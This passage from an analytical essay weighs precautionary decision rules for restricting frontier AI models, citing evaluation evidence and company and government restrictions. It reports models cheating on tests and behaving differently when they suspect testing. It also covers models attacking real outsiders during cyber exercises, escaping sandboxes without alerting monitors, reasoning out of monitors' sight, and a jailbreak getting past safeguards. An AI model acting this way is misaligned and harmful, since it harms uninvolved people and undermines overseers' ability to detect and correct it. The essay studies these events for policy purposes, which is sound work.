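Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option that, at worst, falls least short of what the best choice would have achieved. Both favour restriction in the hospital example, because releasing the model could at worst lose 9, while restricting it could at most give up a gain of 1.

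Maximin and minimax regret can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying and might be saved by adding iron acetate. The chemical would do harm worth 5 to animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the total loss would be 17 if the treatment failed. Minimax regret favours treatment, because leaving a lake to die when treatment would have saved it is 7 worse than treating it, while treating it needlessly is only 5 worse than leaving it alone. Hansson thinks maximin is the more precautionary rule, but others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that precaution gives up.

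A bigger problem for our purposes is that neither rule depends on how likely the danger is. After the good retest, the hospital model had only a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, but its worst outcome was unchanged, so both rules would keep it off the market. The rules can justify starting a restriction on almost no evidence, but not lifting it until someone rules out the danger completely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can confidently estimate the probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. Gardiner compares this to buying insurance. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would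 give the same answer, which leaves us without guidance when precaution means giving up large benefits. Withholding a powerful AI model would often mean giving up such benefits, so it would fail the condition about gains.

Another argument concerns dangers that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes Grant and Quiggin on a regulator choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. That is a reason to raise p or H for a new technology. Surprises from a new pesticide are mostly bad, since it has one intended use and many possible side effects. This is less clear for a general-purpose AI model, which may also turn out to be useful in ways its developer never planned.

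### When the worst outcome is extinction

Suppose someone judges human extinction to be a million times worse than the cost of a year's restriction. The threshold for restricting a model is then about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Hardly anyone could be sure that the risk from a powerful new model is lower than that, so under the formula, it should be restricted before any test has shown a sign of danger. A larger H would lower the threshold further.

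Critics of precaution have long complained about this kind of result. Sandin and colleagues illustrate the complaint with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives each consumer one chance in 10 billion billion of developing cancer over a lifetime. The threshold formula would not justify banning a popular food for containing it, because even if everyone alive ate it, the chance of a single extra case would be less than one in a billion. But the loss from extinction can be large enough to justify a restriction under the formula at almost any probability, however low.

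A common answer is to adopt a *de minimis* rule, which means ignoring probabilities below a fixed level. Sandin and colleagues think supporters of precaution can adopt such a rule, with a lower cut-off than others would choose. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, since a risk just above the cut-off can dominate a decision while one just below it is ignored. Steel adds that the rule does not prevent contradictions, because the probability of harm from a precaution may also exceed the cut-off.

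That could happen here, because a model that might help someone design a lethal virus might also help researchers stop one. If restricting the model has even a small chance of leading to extinction, C becomes enormous as well, and the threshold depends on the ratio between two very large and very uncertain numbers. Someone who counts extinction only as a possible result of releasing the model makes the mistake Sunstein describes, with much larger numbers. They need to compare the chance of extinction with the restriction to the chance without it.

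Relying on the average may also lead to too little caution, because the figures for 1,000 models assumed that gains on some would offset losses on others. Randall argues that ordinary risk management depends on this kind of averaging and is unsuited to a catastrophe that happens once. After extinction, no further models could make up the loss. McKinnon, writing about climate change, argues from justice instead. An unnecessary precaution wastes money that people could have put to better use, but skipping a necessary one may leave later generations struggling to survive. McKinnon considers the second outcome so much more unjust that we should take the precaution even without knowing the probabilities.

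This is a strong argument for precautions that cost only money. It is weaker for halting a technology that might save many lives, because people may then be harmed whether or not it is halted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the threat of extinction from AI is scientifically unsettled in a way that could, in theory, call for precautionary regulation. It leaves open at that point whether the precautionary principle requires governments to act or only justifies action, and how much weight to give the downsides of regulation.

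Very high stakes also make a restriction hard to lift. Suppose the threshold for the model that failed the first test is now one in a million. The good retest, which is right 90 percent of the time, would have to come back negative six times in a row, and any errors in the six results would have to be independent of one another. If even one dangerous model in a thousand has a flaw that this kind of test can never detect, the chance of danger will not fall below one in 5,000, which is 200 times the threshold, however often the developer repeats the test. The developer could lift the restriction only after finding a different kind of test, or a safeguard that works even if the model is dangerous.

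## How far can early signs of a dangerous AI capability be trusted?

The invented test for the hospital model had known error rates, which developers of real frontier models rarely have. They have scores, transcripts and expert opinions, and they have to guess how often such evidence misleads people.

### From exam questions to real break-ins

The cheapest evidence comes from question-and-answer tests. Testers give a model a few hundred questions on a subject such as virology and compare its score with experts' scores. The score measures what the model knows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, reports in its survey of trends that models rival or surpass human experts in a growing number of fields. To infer danger from a high score, we have to assume that a lack of knowledge is what keeps people from doing harm. But knowledge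 may not be enough, just as someone who has passed a written exam on surgery may still be unable to operate.

Test questions also tend to be tidier than real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of an ordinary laboratory.

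Some tests have the model carry out a simulated task. In cybersecurity, this is usually a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Success shows that the model can complete a long chain of steps without losing track of them. Treating that success as a sign of real-world danger assumes that the practice network resembles a real one. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI warned that its networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model that succeeded on them might still fail against a well-defended company.

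Experts can also probe a model by hand. A virologist or a professional hacker spends days with it, follows up on its mistakes and reports how far the model got. This can reveal abilities that a fixed list of questions would miss. But experts may fill in missing steps without noticing, so an answer that looks complete to a virologist could leave an amateur stuck. They also have nothing to compare the result with unless someone else attempts the same task without the model.

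A controlled uplift trial provides that comparison. If researchers randomly choose who gets the model, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. The result may still not apply to real attacks, because attackers may be more skilled or patient than the volunteers, and the harmless task that researchers can ethically set may be easier or harder than the harmful one.

Interpreting a real incident requires the fewest assumptions. Once a model has broken into a company's servers, nobody has to argue about whether the practice network was realistic. But one incident is poor evidence of how often such things happen, and the damage may come with it, so an authority that always waits for an incident gives up the chance to act early.

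### How a test can exaggerate the danger

A model may score well on a test because it remembers the answers, since developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text that can include the test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 2024 by writing new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular school-level test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on the old ones.

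Models also cheat, and undetected cheating inflates the score for the skill the testers meant to measure. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. In one cyber exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Such an attempt shows a dangerous tendency, regardless of the model's score.

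A subtler problem is that a model may work out that its surroundings are fake and behave worse as a result. AISI ran into this in October 2026, when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Each exercise had a legitimate target, but the model could also try to reach it by attacking uninvolved people, such as the volunteers who maintain public software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 percent of runs. In 89 percent of runs, it correctly wrote in its reasoning before acting that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack outsiders because it believed they weren't real, so 32 percent may overestimate how often it would do so on the real internet.

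I would not rely heavily on this excuse, and neither do Järviniemi and colleagues. They recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models have also said they were in a simulation when they were not.

### How a test can miss the danger

Elicitation can make a large difference to test results. On AISI's practice networks, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, performed better the longer testers let it work, with no levelling off up to their maximum budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Testers with a smaller budget would have found it less capable, and a criminal with a larger one might get better performance from it than AISI did.

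A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. In the October exercises, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and the later Opus 5.5 in none. However, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 percent of runs that someone might be testing its conduct, while the newer Anthropic models suggested this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real and how much came from the models suspecting a test.

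Asking a model about its conduct doesn't solve the problem, because its answers can make it look safe when it isn't. The same team took notes that Mythos 5 had made just before it attacked a real software maintainer, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every run with all sixteen additions. When the team also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

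Testers can spot some of these problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but that check is getting weaker. In AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only 6-minute problems this way. If a model can reason that much without writing it down, testers have less reason to conclude that it hasn't recognised a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

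The December report also shows how much a figure can depend on which runs the testers count. They asked models to get out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting a monitor in 45 percent of its attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64 percent of runs overall. If it refused about equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs in the weakest ones. That is the better estimate for the model as tested, while the 45 percent is more relevant to the risk that a thief removes the model's tendency to refuse.

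### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible English. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. Its researchers had found the model's output convincing, but they had no evidence that anyone would use it for harm, or that a shortage of writers was limiting propaganda.

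OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. With the full release, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version that was already public. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but not that any had done so.

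Nine months without evidence of misuse offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI withheld the full model for nearly all of that time, although two graduate students published a replica in August, and anyone who used a smaller version for spam had no reason to report it. But GPT-2 has been freely available ever since, and it never became known as a propaganda tool. The fear about that particular model was very probably a false alarm.

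The warning failed for GPT-2 but came true for later models, at least as a claim that people would use such models to deceive. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none had gained much of an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted influence operations, fraud and other misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It is much less clear how many readers this misuse has deceived.

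### Biological misuse, on paper and in the laboratory

The warning that AI could help people cause biological harm started with exercises that could hardly have produced a reassuring result. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training spend an hour testing whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens more widely accessible. Later that year Anjali Gopal and colleagues ran a similar exercise with an open-weight model, comparing the ordinary version with one whose safeguards they had removed. Neither exercise included a group that used only a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots added to the information already online.

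Two trials from January 2024 compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, and experts judged how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks to biologists and students. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from a model. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a written plan as people with only the internet.

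Two larger studies followed in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The table gives the design and result of each trial that had a comparison group. The accuracy figure for the computer-based study comes from a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

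| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | About a dozen teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written tasks | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for biologists, 0.25 for students; neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plans | 2.5 times the score |
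| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

The last two results measure different things, so they need not conflict. A novice who copies a chatbot's answer gets the chatbot's score, so a trial based on test questions partly measures the model's own performance. Such a trial has a proper comparison group, but we still have to assume that lack of knowledge is what stops novices from causing harm.

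The laboratory trial tested that assumption. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. The researchers trained them only in safety and, before dividing them into groups, in how to use a chatbot. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without them.

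The trial had only nine successes, so it would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, but other results point the same way. People with a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. In one task, people with a model succeeded significantly more often among those who attended nearly every session, but the difference was not significant among all participants. Like the prostate results, this finding deserves some suspicion because it appeared only in a subgroup.

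The volunteers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a model helped. Over the eight weeks, volunteers without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the volunteers' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the models helped so little partly because they frequently gave wrong advice. Another common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't get from text. A better chatbot would not supply that skill, but it would give better advice. The analysts found that models from 2026 were already more accurate, so the reassuring result may not last.

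The analysis was not a new trial, so it doesn't show that novices would now succeed. Researchers found little support for the warning of a large uplift from the models of 2023 and 2024 once they added a comparison group. The laboratory trial makes a large uplift for novices unlikely with the models of mid-2025, but it did not test experts, who might gain more or less. The warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted for the models of late 2026. Anthropic's list of disrupted misuse includes biological misuse, which is evidence that people attempt it, but not that a model made them more capable.

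### Cyberattacks, from practice networks to real ones

Doubts about AI's hacking ability were reasonable in 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4o that year on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, and the model solved 19 percent of the high-school ones, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. Restricting GPT-4o because of its hacking ability would have been hard to defend.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Some security specialists were sceptical because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let others check the claim. Anthropic also said that the attackers succeeded against only a few of about thirty targets, and that Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work.

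Stronger evidence came by accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases involving Claude in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. According to Anthropic, in all four cases Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

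Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, so a real break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

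AISI had its own incident in the same month. It had run one cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

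Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. More effort on the existing tests might not have helped, so this failure differs from poor elicitation.

Even evidence this direct was easy to misread. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September the company had withdrawn that explanation, though the finding that Claude had attacked real targets stood. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of what the model had seen, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Clearer evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote about possible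 harm, but had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing its task.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, there was little evidence that AI models could break into real outside systems without a person directing each step, but models two years later can. The evidence does not yet show that they can breach well-defended targets in general, or that the models available to the public can do the same. Testers had switched off the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents.

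It is much harder to say how often models would do this. After the incidents, AISI and Anthropic each built simulated exercises to measure the rate, and they got very different results for the same models.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
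| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The gap exists partly because Anthropic's measure includes milder steps, such as faking an identity. Its exercises also used an automated examiner that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Both teams found Mythos 5 far worse than the others, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single percentage. A rule that restricted every model above 10 percent would have applied to Opus 5 on Anthropic's test but not on AISI's.

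## Which frontier models have been restricted before proof, and under what rules?

Companies have imposed most of the restrictions on frontier models so far, usually under rules they wrote themselves and often without determining whether the model was dangerous. In June 2026 the US government also ordered restrictions on two named models, then lifted the order after 18 days.

### When a company cannot rule out a threshold

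In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 once a model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons reached a set threshold. Anthropic applied the package without having determined whether Opus 4 needed it.

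The policy required the package for any model past a threshold and for any model the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. Ambiguous test results therefore led to more safeguards, which put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic had been able to meet that burden for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it concluded did not need the package.

Most people who used Opus 4 would hardly have noticed the restrictions. Filters monitored conversations and blocked extended help with weapons, but Anthropic did not design them to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. More than 100 security measures protected the model's parameters from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out such a large file, and someone might notice.

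Anthropic also said that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It identified the evidence relevant to lifting them, but left itself free to keep them anyway and set no date for finishing the tests.

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for its user. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but would treat it as High as a precaution.

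On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, but it did better on questions that required searching obscure publications. It correctly answered four of ten such questions, chosen because OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got them wrong, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI mainly argued that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was slightly better than the last. A company that only checks whether its newest model is much more dangerous than the previous one can pass a threshold without seeing a large step. This is a good reason to start a restriction, but it doesn't help a company decide when to end one. If every model is at least as capable as its predecessor, a company that has rated one High for being close to the threshold will have no reason to rate a later one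 lower. OpenAI soon rated GPT-5's reasoning model High and justified the rating in almost the same words.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level up, the "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Uncertainty had also been enough to start the restrictions on Opus 4.

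OpenAI said at about the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That was a good reason to update it, but a company that can change its threshold when a model is close to reaching it has not really bound itself, whether the new version is stricter or looser. The restriction on Astra did not last long. By October, AFP was reporting that an engineer outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809.

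### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. This restriction, the company's best known, did not come from its safety framework. Early signs during training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use a model widely. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for use only in defending computer systems.

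This restriction was more severe than the decisions of 2025 and was based on stronger evidence. The model had produced working attacks, so nobody had to infer from exam scores that it might be able to hack.

Anthropic said in a footnote to Mythos Preview's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the limited release. Until February, the policy required the company to decide for each model whether a threshold called for a particular level of protection. The version that replaced it still requires the company to say whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, for the risk that the model might act against its developers' wishes, and for its ability to automate research. It judged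 that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy did not cover hacking, the capability that led to the restriction.

Acting outside the policy let Anthropic respond to a danger the policy did not cover. But nobody could have used the policy to make Anthropic hold the model back or to predict what would end the restriction.

The restriction ended less than three months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. It had previously considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic changed course because it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards and built stronger classifiers, not because it had found such models less dangerous than it thought. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests, and when one does, a weaker model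 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also released the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards removed, to a small group of security specialists as Mythos 5.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards too broad at launch, blocking almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. In August it rewrote the rules for the classifier and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative would have been to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Launching with the broad filter gave people earlier access for unrelated tasks, such as work on spreadsheets,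 while people with ordinary biology questions had to wait.

By November Anthropic had repeated its split between two versions of a model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

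Requiring customers to apply for access moves part of the burden of proof from the developer to the customer. A hospital's security team, for example, has to prove its identity before it can use the model to look for weaknesses. This is a nuisance, but it gives each restriction a clear end, because the restriction stops applying to an organisation once Anthropic accepts its application.

### Pausing the training itself

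In summer 2026, models broke into outside systems during tests, which led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt some work on unreleased models. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks shut down the riskier practice environments used in reinforcement learning.

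In August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. On 1 September, it disclosed pauses that were narrower than the general halt it had argued against, but they suggest its safeguards had not been enough for all of its work.

By then most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or installed better monitoring. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. These are among the clearest conditions any company has set for lifting a restriction, because they specify the work that must be finished. They were also easier to write than most, because the engineers knew from the incidents what to fix. A company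 that only suspects a dangerous capability may not know what would count as fixing it.

In November Anthropic acted on much less evidence. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the spring the company had concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. On 5 November METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

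Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on effects observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups.

A forecast is the weakest trigger in these cases, since even the rat study in our food-dye example concerned a dye that existed. A forecast can still be a sensible trigger for a danger that might grow faster than a company can measure it and respond. But nobody can disprove a forecast about future models by testing the current one, so a restriction based on one needs a different condition for being lifted, such as a date by which the predicted speed-up should have appeared. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the forecast. METR said Anthropic had redacted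 most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

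Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the delay in its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The two figures measure different things, and both could be right. Six weeks is the delay to one training run. Smaller-scale research and work at other companies continued in the meantime, so a much shorter delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities is plausible. If the forecasters are roughly right, the world gains almost no time, and the delay is worthwhile only if Anthropic uses it to do security and alignment work that it would otherwise have skipped.

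Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. An independent evaluator inside the company could answer the question better than either reader. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

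Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughable. Having earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, Häggström likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

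The restriction is mild but unusually well specified. It applies to every model that advances the frontier, even if there has been no warning, and it ends on a known day. An inspector with access to the company's records could check whether staff had followed it, though someone would still have to decide which models "advance the frontier". It would be much harder to check whether the filters had "improved" enough to resume releases.

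### Why the restrictions ended

None of these companies lifted its restriction because the evidence of danger had weakened. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it had better safeguards, loosened the biology filter because it had a more accurate one, and reopened most of its training environments under new protections. When it announced the looser filter, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

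The closest example is the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model after months without strong evidence of misuse, but did not say its original fear had been mistaken.

One reason may be that companies replace their models so quickly. By the time anyone could settle whether Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, Anthropic had more capable models to worry about, and a reassuring answer about an old model would have helped it little. The question is also hard to settle. A year after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was still "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It kept strong safeguards on Mythos Preview partly for that reason.

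Mild restrictions also attract little opposition. Most customers never trigger a filter on weapons questions, so few of them will campaign for its removal, much as few people had a reason to fight the FDA's advice on caffeine. Keeping a filter too long does little damage if it causes users little trouble. But the biology filter on Fable 5 did cause trouble for people who wanted medical information, and the complaints gave Anthropic a reason to keep working on it.

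### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government imposed the most severe restriction on any publicly available frontier model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it placed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. That included the security specialists who had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws.

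Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, so most of what is known about its grounds comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

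Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older products. The Amazon report had shown that the safeguards could fail, but like the early exercises on biological misuse, it lacked a comparison, so it had not shown that an attacker gained anything from the failure.

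Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result. But it named the models it had tested, and both Amazon and the government had the original report, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. The company also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also promised, among other things, to give the government earlier access to important new models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and share information about serious jailbreaks quickly.

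The retests, the classifier and the promises all came before the government's decision, so it is hard to know which of them mattered. Anthropic had said on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws. If that argument had been enough, the order could have ended within the week. In practice, the company bore the burden of proof but had not been told what standard it had to meet.

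The order's effects also continued after the models returned. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter than before, although the evidence against it had weakened. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a group of government-approved American organisations, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

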